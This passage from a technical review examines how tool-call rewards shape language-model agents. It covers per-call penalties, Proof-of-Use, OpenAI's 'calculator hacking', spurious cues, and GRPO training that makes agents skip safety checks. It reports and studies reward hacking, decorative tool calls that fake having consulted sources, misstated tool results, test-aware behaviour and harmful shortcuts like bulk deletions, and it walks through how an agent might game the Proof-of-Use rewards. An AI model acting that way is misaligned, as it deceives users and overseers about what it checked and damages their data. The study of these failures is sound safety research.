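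The size of the charge matters only when the agent can do without the call. Srinivasan repeated the sweep in a version where every question needed exactly one correct call and the agent lost the whole reward for the answer if it skipped that call. Charges up to 0.50 made no difference. On the shared drive, a lookup before deleting is more like a tool call on an easy question, because the clean-up usually earns full credit without it.

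### Charging language models

The best-known argument for penalising each tool call by a language model comes from Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*. They argue that if training rewards only the final answer, the model has no incentive to limit its tool calls, so it searches even for information it could supply without searching. They also claim that the model relies on its tools instead of developing its own reasoning, which they call cognitive offloading.

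The claim about waste has good support. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO made 3.28 searches per question, compared with 1.74 for a 3-billion-parameter model, although one would expect the larger model to know more and search less. The claim about reasoning is harder to assess because the direct evidence is mostly individual examples.

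Wang and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks with the number of calls $m$. In the PPO version the factor is

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \cos\!\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m + c}\right)$$

where $c$ is the maximum number of calls, four in the search experiments. A correct answer with no calls scores 1, with one call 0.87, with two 0.71 and with four 0.50. A wrong answer scores 0 however few calls it took. They had also tried adding the two parts together, and found that the model raised its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

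Multiplying removes the reward for a wrong answer that uses few tool calls, but a model can still earn more by guessing. A model that answers from memory and is right 55% of the time averages a reward of 0.55, even though it is wrong almost half the time. A model that always gets the right answer after four searches averages 0.50.

In the experiments, the larger model lost almost nothing. These are the PPO results:

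| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, no charge | Accuracy, with charge | Calls, no charge | Calls, with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Natural Questions | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 |
| 7B, HotpotQA | 38.0% | 38.3% | 3.74 | 1.46 |
| 3B, Natural Questions | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| 3B, HotpotQA | 27.9% | 26.0% | 1.72 | 1.03 |

The smaller model lost nearly five points on Natural Questions. With GRPO, accuracy on these benchmarks rose at both sizes while calls fell, so the loss isn't inevitable. In the search experiments, the researchers also changed the prompt to tell the model to call tools only when necessary, and some of the reduction in calls may come from that change. They did not change the prompt in their mathematics experiments, where the tool was a code interpreter, and calls still fell by half to two thirds.

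Their preferred measure, *tool productivity*, divides the number of correct answers by the number of calls. For the 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, it rose by 51% while accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5%. A model that made almost no calls could have very high productivity despite poor accuracy. The measure helps find wasted calls, but it can't distinguish selective tool use from underuse.

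Others have since tried the same charge, with mixed results. When *ToolSciVer* added it to the training of a model that verifies scientific claims, calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and accuracy rose by four to five points on two benchmarks. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a rival charge that depends on difficulty, says the original consistently lowers accuracy and cites a drop of 14.2%, which matches the relative fall from 23.3% to 20.0% that Wang and colleagues had reported on a mathematics exam. The exam has 30 questions, so that drop is one question and *AdaTIR*'s own gain of 6.6 points on the exam is two.

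The most serious failure happened when Ye and colleagues trained a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, using their own implementation of the GRPO version of this charge. After step 300, the model had almost stopped calling tools, at 0.01 calls per attempt. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters did not collapse this way. The GRPO version compares each attempt with the correct attempt that made the fewest calls. The standard therefore becomes stricter as the model makes fewer calls, and one lucky guess without tools can make every careful attempt count as wasteful. Once no attempt in a group makes a call, training has no example in which a call helped.

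### Charging less when the question is hard

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, object to applying the same penalty to every tool call. Only a few attempts at a hard question succeed, and heavily penalising the calls in those attempts can discourage the searches that made them succeed. They want to penalise only *tool abuse*, their term for calls the model could have managed without.

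Ordinary training gives little evidence of this, because a model that has learned to use tools rarely attempts a question without them. Their method, EAPO, therefore forbids tools in at least two of the sixteen attempts at each question. It then measures difficulty $d$ as the fraction of the sixteen that fail, and multiplies the reward of attempt $i$ by

$$d + (1 - d)\,e^{-\beta(c_i - c_{\min})}$$

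Here $c_i$ is the number of calls in the attempt, $c_{\min}$ is the fewest calls in any correct attempt, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The main experiments use $\beta = 1$. Attempts without tools keep their full reward.

A correct attempt that makes two calls more than the minimum keeps about 24% of its reward if 14 of the 16 attempts succeed ($d$ = 0.125), and about 89% if only two succeed ($d$ = 0.875). The penalty is therefore weak everywhere early in training, when the model fails often, and grows as the model improves.

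In tests of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, EAPO's average score across nine benchmarks was 7% to 10% higher than GRPO's in relative terms, and it made 18% to 25% fewer tool calls. For the 7-billion-parameter model, all of the reduction came from questions that needed searches, where the average number of calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08. On mathematics, the average rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99.

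EAPO also gives more weight to tokens the model was unsure about when the answer is right, so comparing it with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the charge. A test that removed only the reward shaping comes closer. Without the shaping, calls on HotpotQA rose from 1.99 to 3.49 and F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, fell from 54.1 to 51.2, so the extra searches weren't helping in that test. Chen and colleagues suggest that indiscriminate calls can reduce accuracy.

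In *Act Wisely*, Yan (2026) scores accuracy and efficiency separately, so that the model learns to solve the task before it learns to limit its tool calls. The resulting model, Metis, makes far fewer calls and is also more accurate.

Ye and colleagues instead fix a budget for each question before training, based on a successful attempt from existing data, so the standard cannot get stricter as the model learns to make fewer calls. Their formula also penalises an attempt for evidence it fails to find. An attempt with no calls therefore receives the same penalty as one that finds everything and uses its whole budget. With this reward, the 27-billion-parameter model kept calling tools throughout training. After training, it succeeded on 57.4% of GAIA tasks with 5.2 calls per task, compared with 51.3% and 10.7 calls before.

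Even so, the 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on all four of the other benchmarks. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it scored 63.2% at its low-effort setting, compared with 75.8% before training. Most of these questions need only two pieces of information, so there were few unnecessary searches to remove, and the penalty on each call began to remove useful ones.

### Accuracy and cost are not harm

In these experiments, researchers gave agents calculators, search engines, code interpreters and test runners, and measured accuracy and the number of calls. The results show that a small term in the reward can change how often an agent calls a tool, sometimes drastically. None of the experiments tested whether an agent would choose a dangerous tool, so they do not show that an agent comes to prefer harmful ones.

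A stable success rate can also hide the loss of necessary calls. In Ye and colleagues' experiments on GAIA, the low-effort setting of the 9-billion-parameter model cut calls by 59% while its success rate stayed about the same. But the language model that judged the calls classed 21% of the removed ones as necessary for the answer.

None of these formulas has a term for calls that protect something the task's score doesn't measure. Suppose a single bulk deletion clears the shared drive and happens to do no damage, while the careful path takes four calls. Under the GRPO formula of Wang and colleagues, the careful path would earn 0.59 of the deletion's reward. EAPO would treat the clean-up as an easy task, because every attempt that is allowed to use tools succeeds, and the careful path would earn about 0.17.

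## Tool calls that earn reward without being used

A per-call bonus or penalty depends on how many calls the agent makes, not on how it uses the results. An agent can look up a file's details, ignore them and delete the file anyway. A call is *decorative* if changing what the tool returns would not change the agent's answer or its next action.

This definition depends on what the agent would do if the call returned a different result, not on what it would do without the call. Suppose a lookup shows that a file has a backup, and the agent deletes the file, as it would have done without looking. The lookup was still a real check if the agent would have kept the file on learning that it was the only copy, and was decorative only if the agent would have deleted the file whatever the result.

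Measures of wasted calls therefore can't identify the decorative ones. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about images and found that they made most of their calls on questions that a version without tools also got right. *ToolGate* (2026) compared such an agent's answer just before and just after each call and found that most calls left it unchanged. These results show that the calls seldom help, but not how many were decorative, because a call that confirms a correct answer also leaves it unchanged.

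An agent also shouldn't always follow its tools. *ToolGate* also looked at 309 calls in which the tool's output was wrong and the agent's answer had been right. The agent changed to a wrong answer in 43 of them and kept the right answer in the rest, as a user would want. So a fair test for decorative calls has to change the output in a way that ought to affect the agent's answer.

### Why a search is easier to ignore than a sum

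*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models are more likely to make calls whose results they don't use with retrieval tools, such as web search, than with calculators and code interpreters. A calculator's output is often the answer, and a failure shows up as a wrong value or an error message. If a model can't multiply two eight-digit numbers by itself, a correct product is good evidence that it used the calculator. A search returns text that the model must read and combine with what it already knows. If the model already knew the capital of Australia, a correct answer doesn't show whether it read the search results.

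*Breaking the Chain* (2026) provides some support for this. It measured how faithfully models' final answers follow an intermediate result. On AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, faithfulness fell short of perfect by as much as 0.63 when the model worked out the last step itself, but by at most 0.03 when a tool did.

Whether a model uses a tool's output seems to depend mostly on whether it can reach the answer without it. Cropping an image is as exact an operation as multiplication, yet agents make crops that don't contribute to their answers. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two agents trained to find small objects in large images by zooming in. A language model judged that at least one crop contained the relevant object in 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. In the remaining cases, the agent had cropped the wrong region and still answered correctly,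 perhaps by guessing from the answer options. A third agent, Thyme, called its tools in fewer than 10% of attempts and often reasoned about a cropped image that it had never made.

This test probably understates the problem, since an agent can also crop the right region and ignore it. *CodeV* attributes the problem to rewards that depend mostly on the final answer, and suggests that bonuses for making a call add to it. The suggestion about bonuses is reasonable, but the paper does not test it by varying the bonus.

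### False assurance

An unnecessary tool call wastes a little money. A call whose result the agent ignores can also mislead the user, who sees that the agent searched and concludes that it checked its answer.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to the appearance of research. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes in which users chose between answers from two search-equipped models. For roughly 800 conversations, a language model also classified whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Users favoured irrelevant citations almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 in a statistical model of the votes), though this is a correlation and other features of the answers may explain part of it.

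Expert readers may be harder to impress with extra citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons by researchers who could open the cited sources. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in their variety raised it by 1.8. Four language models that judged the same answers without access to the sources favoured variety more strongly, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. Developers often use judges like these to compute rewards, and an agent trained this way might earn more by citing a wider range of pages, including pages it never used.

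For agents that act, false assurance can be more dangerous. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gave three agents 43 tasks and, in one condition, withheld a record that was decisive for the action. The agents then acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often, so the record did influence them, but they still acted in about half of the episodes. In 65 of the 66 episodes where an agent acted without the record, it had called the tool that should have supplied it. The experiment involved no training and doesn't show whether the agents noticed that the record was missing before they acted. But a supervisor who only checked that the log contained the right lookup would have approved nearly all of these actions. A rule that requires a lookup before each deletion on the shared drive has the same weakness.

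### Rewarding the use of evidence

Ma and colleagues studied agents that research a question with several retrieval tools. Web search returns titles and snippets, a browser extracts passages from a page, and other tools query a document collection or a knowledge graph. The usual reward for such agents is

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1 - \lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

where the first score is for well-formed output, including tool calls, the second is for a correct answer, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. They define *tool-call hacking* as earning a high reward of this kind while the agent's reasoning and actions do not depend on what the tools return.

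The formula never rewards ignoring a result more than reading it. With $\lambda = 0.2$, an agent that makes well-formed searches but answers from memory, and is right 60% of the time, averages $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.68$. If reading the results would make it right 80% of the time, it would average 0.84. This whole advantage comes from questions that the agent can't answer from memory. On the others, the two rewards are equal, so nothing discourages the agent from ignoring what it finds. They would still be equal without the format score. Tool-call hacking is therefore not always shaping exploitation, because the base reward alone can fail to distinguish reading the results from ignoring them.

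To see what this reward does when an agent has more tools, Ma and colleagues retrained an existing research agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set. They call the result DeepResearcher+. Web searches came to make up 94.6% of its calls and the browser only 3.2%, so it kept searching and hardly ever opened a page. They track this with the normalised entropy of the agent's choices,

$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

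where $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$ and $K$ is the number of tools. Equal use of all the tools gives 1 and exclusive use of one gives 0. The shares above give about 0.2. The researchers' explanation is that web search earned some reward early in training, so training reinforced it, and the agent then tried the other tools too rarely to learn their value.

They treat this collapse as a symptom of tool-call hacking, but an agent could rely on one search engine and still read every snippet carefully. In a second, more direct test, they replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content" and kept its structure. DeepResearcher carried on as though it had found the information. They report seeing this consistently but give only one example and no rate, so it is unclear how often the agent ignores its evidence.

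The paper's remedy, also called Proof-of-Use, gives every retrieved item an identifier. After each tool response, the agent must first state whether the response was helpful (yes or no) and list the identifiers of the items it relies on. Training then adds three scores to the usual one for correctness.

- The *citation reward* is +1 for a step if the statement is well-formed, the cited identifiers exist, and the verdict matches the list (a "yes" needs at least one identifier and a "no" must have none). Otherwise it is −1. The program averages it over the steps, so extra calls don't accumulate reward.

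- The *evidence reward* comes from a perturbation test. Let $q$ be the probability the agent gives to "yes" after the real response. If it said yes, the program replaces the cited text with something off-topic and measures the new probability $q'$. The reward is $q - q'$, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.05 earns 0.9. If the agent said no, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage written by a language model, and the reward is $q' - q$.

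- The *support reward*, between 0 and 1, is a judge model's estimate of how well the cited evidence supports the final answer. It is zero if the agent used no tools.

The total is

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{cite}} + R_{\text{evidence}} + \alpha R_{\text{support}} + (1 - \alpha) R_{\text{correct}}}{3}$$

or −1 if the basic format is invalid. The weight $\alpha$ starts high and falls as the agent's answers improve, which shifts the emphasis from support to correctness.

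Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on worked examples from GPT-5 and then trained it on this reward with GRPO. A language model judged the answers, with these percentages correct:

| Benchmark | DeepResearcher | DeepResearcher+ | Proof-of-Use, worked examples only | Proof-of-Use, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.3 | 61.7 | 45.5 | 67.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 66.6 | 67.4 | 41.9 | 78.0 |
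| Natural Questions | 61.9 | 58.7 | 56.0 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 85.0 | 82.1 | 60.6 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 29.3 | 26.5 | 12.4 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 72.8 | 70.4 | 35.2 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 52.7 | 54.5 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

The extra tools made DeepResearcher worse on five of the seven benchmarks. Proof-of-Use did best on all seven by this measure, but another agent beat it on three by F1, which scores word overlap with the correct answer. Adding an irrelevant tool also hurt Proof-of-Use less. Its score on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

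The accuracy results are good, but they are only indirect evidence that the agent uses what it retrieves. They also don't isolate the effect of the new rewards, because there was no comparison with the same fine-tuned model trained using only the format and correctness rewards.

### Could an agent game the new rewards?

The formulas leave room for it. Take a question that the agent can answer correctly from memory, and suppose that $\alpha$ has fallen to 0.2. The probabilities behind the evidence scores are invented:

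| Behaviour | Citation | Evidence | Support | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the results and bases the answer on them | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Checks only whether the results are on topic, then answers from memory; the cited page happens to agree | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| The same, but the cited page does not support the answer | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Always says "yes" and cites the first result, which happens to agree | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
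| Answers without tools | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

The perturbation test reduces the reward of an agent that always says "yes" by about a third. But the test measures only the verdict, not whether the answer changes, so an agent can pass by recognising on-topic text, which is much easier than using it. In the third row, the user gets a correct answer with a citation that doesn't support it, and the agent's reward falls by only 0.07. The reduction gets smaller as $\alpha$ falls.

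In the last row, a correct answer without tools earns barely a quarter of what the same answer earns after a search, so the reward strongly favours searching even when the agent has nothing to look up. The passages inserted in the evidence test need not be true, so the agent earns more by finding plausible but made-up passages helpful, which could be a bad habit on the open web.

Ma and colleagues don't report that their agent did any of this, and learning to read may be the easier route on hard questions. But agents may game other rewards for good process in similar ways. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) trains agents partly on a language model's judgement of whether they followed a sound procedure, such as repeatedly fixing and retrying. It warns that an agent could satisfy such a judge by running the same test several times. To counter this, it uses fixed rules that deduct a point for repeated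 or empty commands. The rules never add points, so an agent can't earn reward from them.

The *CodeV* agent has a simpler reward, given for crops that contain something relevant to the question. The judge receives only the question and the tool's output, so persuasive reasoning from the agent can't affect the score. The agent made relevant crops about 1.3 to 2 times as often as earlier tool-using agents. However, the reward and the measure of success both test only whether the crop was relevant, so an agent could do well on both without using the crop to answer the question.

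### Calculator hacking

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a related failure in a widely used product. In *calculator hacking*, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. The call may not be strictly decorative, since the model may use the number it gets back. But as with a decorative search, the user believes that the model consulted sources when it did not.

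The paper mainly describes a way to estimate such failures before a model is released. In *deployment simulation*, the developer takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders count each kind of misbehaviour in these replies, then count it again in real traffic after release. A retrospective test on GPT-5.1 showed that the method would have revealed calculator hacking before launch.

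Forecasting its frequency in GPT-5.4 went badly:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it tripled, to about one turn in 2,800. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error among the 20 categories. A forecast of no change would have been much closer. For misstated or invented tool results, which are about six times as common, the forecast was nearly exact.

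Williams and colleagues attribute the miss mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, their largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was in the software that generated the replies, which they have since changed. A deeper difficulty is that a tool's response often depends on things outside the conversation, such as the current state of a website or a folder. In a separate test on coding agents, they had a language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Another model, asked to tell real episodes from simulated ones, was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the imitating model didn't have that extra information, the other model was wrong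 only 11.6% of the time.

The approach has a clear advantage over purpose-built tests, which models easily recognise. In every group of traditional tests, a detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of episodes as tests, while it classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations that way. An agent that performs its checks properly only when it suspects a test would behave better on a traditional benchmark than in real use.

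Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking a form of reward hacking, but they do not identify the reward that encouraged it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among deceptive behaviours under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests what the model gained, but neither the name nor the rates show what in training encouraged the behaviour. It could have been a bonus for using the browser or a penalty for poor citations.

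### Learning the wrong reason

An agent can also make useless calls because of a coincidence in its training data. *Spurious Tool Use* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from a Python interpreter. In each run the researchers added a meaningless cue to every factual question, such as a label resembling a web index entry. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They then put the same cue on mathematics problems, where a search is no use, and counted how often the agent searched:

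| Cue during training | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| The word "reference" as a tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Instruction to mark the final answer with tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and DeepMath is harder. With the web index label, the agent searched on two fifths of the GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was only 1.4 percentage points lower than without the label. The instruction to mark the answer lowered accuracy more, by 11.8 points. Agents trained without that cue showed no such drop.

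The habit did not form for Python. When the researchers put cues that suggest programming on the mathematics problems during training, the agent made few extra Python calls on factual questions. They think this is because the agent had learned to use search well, and so had a successful habit to attach to the cue, but had no such habit for Python. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

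The cue's meaning also mattered. When programming cues accompanied the factual questions instead, the agent learned those questions well but searched at most 3.5 percentage points more often when it saw a cue on a mathematics problem. So the strong effect needed both a tool the agent had mastered and a cue that suggested that tool. The evidence that mastery matters is thin, though, because search was always the mastered tool and Python always the other one, and some other difference between the tools could explain the result. The obvious test is to use programming cues to train an agent that has mastered Python.

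The cue had a large effect only when it was strongly correlated with the tool. For the answer-tag cue, the researchers varied the share of cued training questions that went with search. At 100%, the cue raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 percentage points, and at 80% by 11.7. At 70% the effect was zero, and at 60% and 50% it was about 1 to 2 points. These results suggest a threshold just below 80%, but they come from a single cue and one training run at each level.

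The bulk deletion scores well because the reward favours it, whereas here the reward may be entirely correct on the training data. If the cue correlates perfectly with factual questions in training, "search when the question asks for a fact" and "search when the cue is present" lead to the same calls and earn the same reward, even with a penalty per call. The two rules lead to different calls only when the cue appears somewhere new, which makes this a case of goal misgeneralisation.

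In the shared-drive example, the cue might be a ticket form that appeared in training only with backed-up drives. Raising the penalty for lost files would not stop the agent from skipping the lookup when it saw the form, because no request with that form led to a loss in training. Adding training requests that involve drives without backups would help only if some of them used the same form.

*Spurious Tool Use* instead adds a *tool-necessity reward*. A language model judges from the question, the tool and the input whether a competent model could answer correctly without that tool. If so, the agent loses 0.5 for the call. Necessary calls earn nothing extra, so the agent has no incentive to make more of them. With this penalty, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems, with or without a cue, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose to about 92% with each of the three cues.

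It isn't obvious why this worked. If every search on a cued training question had been necessary, an agent following the rule "search when the cue is present" would never have incurred the penalty. The penalty may have applied to occasional searches on mathematics problems, or to searches on factual questions that the judge thought a good model would know. Either would give the agent a reason to attend to the question itself. Or the agent may have become reluctant to search at all, which would do no harm on mathematics problems, the only kind covered by the published results with this reward.

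The judge also can't detect a decorative call on a question that does need a search, because it isn't shown how the agent uses the result. Its instructions class double-checking as unnecessary, so on the shared drive it would probably deduct 0.5 for each of the careful path's three checks. With no other deduction for calls, the careful path would score −0.5, and the bulk deletion would score higher unless the penalty for destroying needed files exceeded 18.75.

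## Rare harm and the average reward

A check works much like an insurance premium. On the shared drive, the careful path's three checks together lower the agent's reward by 0.15 in every episode, but they make a difference only in the 8% of episodes in which a bulk deletion would destroy needed files. An agent that maximises its average reward should run the checks only if this reduction is smaller than the average loss they prevent, which is why it prefers the careful path only when the penalty for harm is above 1.875. People often buy insurance even when the premium is higher than the average loss it covers. Most homeowners, for example, buy home insurance, although premiums also cover the insurer's own costs and so exceed the average payout.

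Dong and colleagues focus on this difference. They argue that GRPO teaches agents to skip checks because it maximises the average reward, and that a larger penalty for harm doesn't correct this. Their alternative, Tail-Aware Post-training (TAP), gives most of the weight in each update to the worst attempts.

### A reward that charges for checks

Every episode in the study earns

$$R = T - DH - \lambda\, n_{\text{calls}} - c\, n_{\text{checks}} - c_0 I_{\text{idle}}$$

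$T$ is the credit for the task, from 0 to 1. $H$ is the amount of harm, and $D$ is the penalty per unit of harm. Every tool call has a penalty of $\lambda$, and a check, meaning a call that reveals the hidden danger, has an additional penalty of $c$. $I_{\text{idle}}$ is 1 if the agent achieved nothing and did no harm, and $c_0$ is the penalty in that case, which stops an agent from scoring well by doing nothing.

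The study uses three sets of tasks. In all of them the request is harmless, and the agent can discover the danger only by checking.

SafeTask covers 64 business domains, such as payroll and warehouse stock. The danger is present in 12.4% of episodes, averaged over its 1,295 tasks. In one task, the agent has to shut down four test systems, and in dangerous episodes the name "qa" points to the production servers. The shortcut nearly always takes two calls, a bulk action and a closing report, while the careful path takes a median of seven calls. The median extra penalty for a check is 0.15, three times the median penalty for a call.

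CAPE-Bench consists of pairs of tasks that differ in one hidden fact, such as who owns a file, and that fact determines whether the requested action breaks a rule. The agent can ask for permission first. In the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the customer may have changed their mind about an order, and the agent finds out only if it asks for confirmation. Neither benchmark specifies how common the danger is, so Dong and colleagues set it at 10%.

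### Harm before and after training

The researchers trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the table, harm is the percentage of dangerous episodes in which the agent did damage, and completion is the percentage of safe episodes in which it finished the task.

| Model and benchmark | Harm, untrained | Harm, GRPO | Harm, TAP | Completion, untrained | Completion, GRPO | Completion, TAP |
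|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6 | 99.7 | 66.5 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2 | 86.3 | 0.0 | 64.8 | 85.9 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, τ-bench | 51.2 | 55.2 | 3.1 | 16.3 | 13.7 | 20.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8 | 99.3 | 81.6 | 88.2 | 98.9 | 94.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4 | 86.1 | 27.9 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, SafeTask | 78.9 | 99.0 | 56.9 | 95.9 | 99.5 | 94.8 |
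| Gemma-3-4B, CAPE-Bench | 50.6 | 98.6 | 25.4 | 85.0 | 98.7 | 96.1 |

GRPO increased harm in every row. The increase is easier to see on CAPE-Bench, because on SafeTask the untrained models already took the shortcut most of the time. On CAPE-Bench, all three models did harm in half of the dangerous episodes or fewer before training, and in 86% or more afterward.

TAP brought harm below the untrained level in every row, mostly without making the agents less useful. Completion stayed within about five points of GRPO's except for OLMo-3-7B on CAPE-Bench, where it was ten points lower. On that benchmark, Qwen3-8B learned to ask for permission in almost every episode and then did the work. The problem was much harder to fix on SafeTask, where the models still did harm in 57% to 82% of dangerous episodes after TAP.

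Dong and colleagues also added an instruction to the untrained models' prompts, telling them to check that an action is safe before changing or deleting data. On SafeTask this lowered harm by 5 to 8 points, and for OLMo-3-7B it led to a slightly lower harm rate than TAP did (80.0% against 81.6%). On CAPE-Bench it raised harm a little for all three models.

TAP mostly preserved general ability, except that Gemma-3-4B got worse at recognising when none of its tools fits a request. Its accuracy at this fell from 51% to 38% in one part of a function-calling benchmark and from 57% to 42% in another, whereas GRPO improved it in both.

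### Why a larger penalty does little under GRPO

Raising $D$, the obvious response to these results, helps less under GRPO because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose one attempt in a group of $G$ does harm and loses $P$, and that $P$ is so large that the differences among the other attempts hardly matter. Count the others' reward as 0. The group mean is then $-P/G$. The harmful attempt is $P(G-1)/G$ below the mean, and each of the others is $P/G$ above it. The standard deviation works out to $P\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the harmful attempt's advantage is

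$$A = \frac{-P(G-1)/G}{P\sqrt{G-1}/G} = -\sqrt{G-1}$$

The penalty $P$ cancels out of the limit, so making it larger barely changes the advantage once it is already large. In the groups of 32 that Dong and colleagues used, the advantage of a single harmful attempt is close to −5.57 whether the penalty is a hundred or a million. With $k$ harmful attempts in a group of $G$, the advantage of each tends to $-\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$.

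Even with this limit, groups with a harmful attempt should on balance encourage checking, because attempts that check get a small positive advantage, while attempts that skip the check sometimes get the large negative one. But a group can also be calm, meaning that none of its attempts does harm. The rewards then differ only by the amounts deducted for calls and checks. If one attempt out of 32 checked and the other 31 took the shortcut, the one that checked has the lowest reward. Its advantage is also $-\sqrt{31}$, or −5.57, so the small deduction for checking counts as much as a catastrophe does in a group where one occurred.

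The pricing-table task from SafeTask shows how this balances out. The danger is present in 10% of episodes. A shortcut that does no damage scores 0.90, and a catastrophe scores −0.70. The cheapest safe route, a check followed by the bulk action, scores 0.65 (ignoring two further calls that the agent needs if it finds the danger). Suppose one attempt in a group of 32 takes the safe route and the rest take the shortcut. Averaged over many such groups, the attempt that checked gets these advantages:

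| Penalty for the catastrophe | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.43 | −0.09 |
| 2.80 (4 times) | −0.13 | +0.12 |
| 5.60 (8 times) | −0.03 | +0.39 |
| Unlimited | +0.10 | Unlimited |

At four times the original penalty, the shortcut averages 0.53, less than the safe route's 0.65. GRPO would still make checking rarer, because the check gets an advantage of −5.57 in each calm group, which outweighs the fact that fewer than 4% of groups are calm. When the danger is present in only 8% of episodes, calm groups are twice as common, and the check's average advantage stays negative (about −0.15) even with an unlimited penalty.

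Dong and colleagues tested larger penalties by multiplying every negative reward by 4 or 8. The table gives the harm rates on SafeTask, along with two other variants:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| GRPO, penalty × 4 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| GRPO, penalty × 8 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.9 |
| GRPO with a limit on harm | 99.1 | 97.2 | 96.8 |
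| TAP without standardised rewards | 71.9 | 90.8 | 99.6 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 81.6 | 56.9 |

Even the eightfold penalty left harm above 94%, and where harm did fall, the agents were not checking more often. Dong and colleagues conclude that training has to stop comparing policies by their average reward. The pricing-table example points to a narrower conclusion, because the average reward favours the check once the penalty is four times larger, and only the division prevents training from favouring it too. Some developers already leave the division out, as in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. Dong and colleagues did not try a larger penalty without the division, so they haven't ruled out this simplest fix, although very large penalties would then produce very large and noisy updates.

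### Setting a limit on harm

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the designer sets a maximum rate of harm instead of a fixed penalty. A weight on harm, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls once it complies, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty.

Dong and colleagues found that this made almost no difference on SafeTask and had mixed results on CAPE-Bench. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it reduced harm on CAPE-Bench from 98.6% to 67.6% for Gemma-3-4B and from 86.1% to 71.5% for OLMo-3-7B, but increased it from 86.3% to 91.4% for Qwen3-8B.

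Girgis and colleagues had more success, and they explain what can go wrong. If the software first combines the reward and the weighted harm into one number and then divides by its standard deviation, changing the weight on harm also changes the influence of everything else. They recommend standardising the two separately and combining them afterwards:

$$A_i = \mu_R Z_{R,i} - \mu_H Z_{H,i}$$

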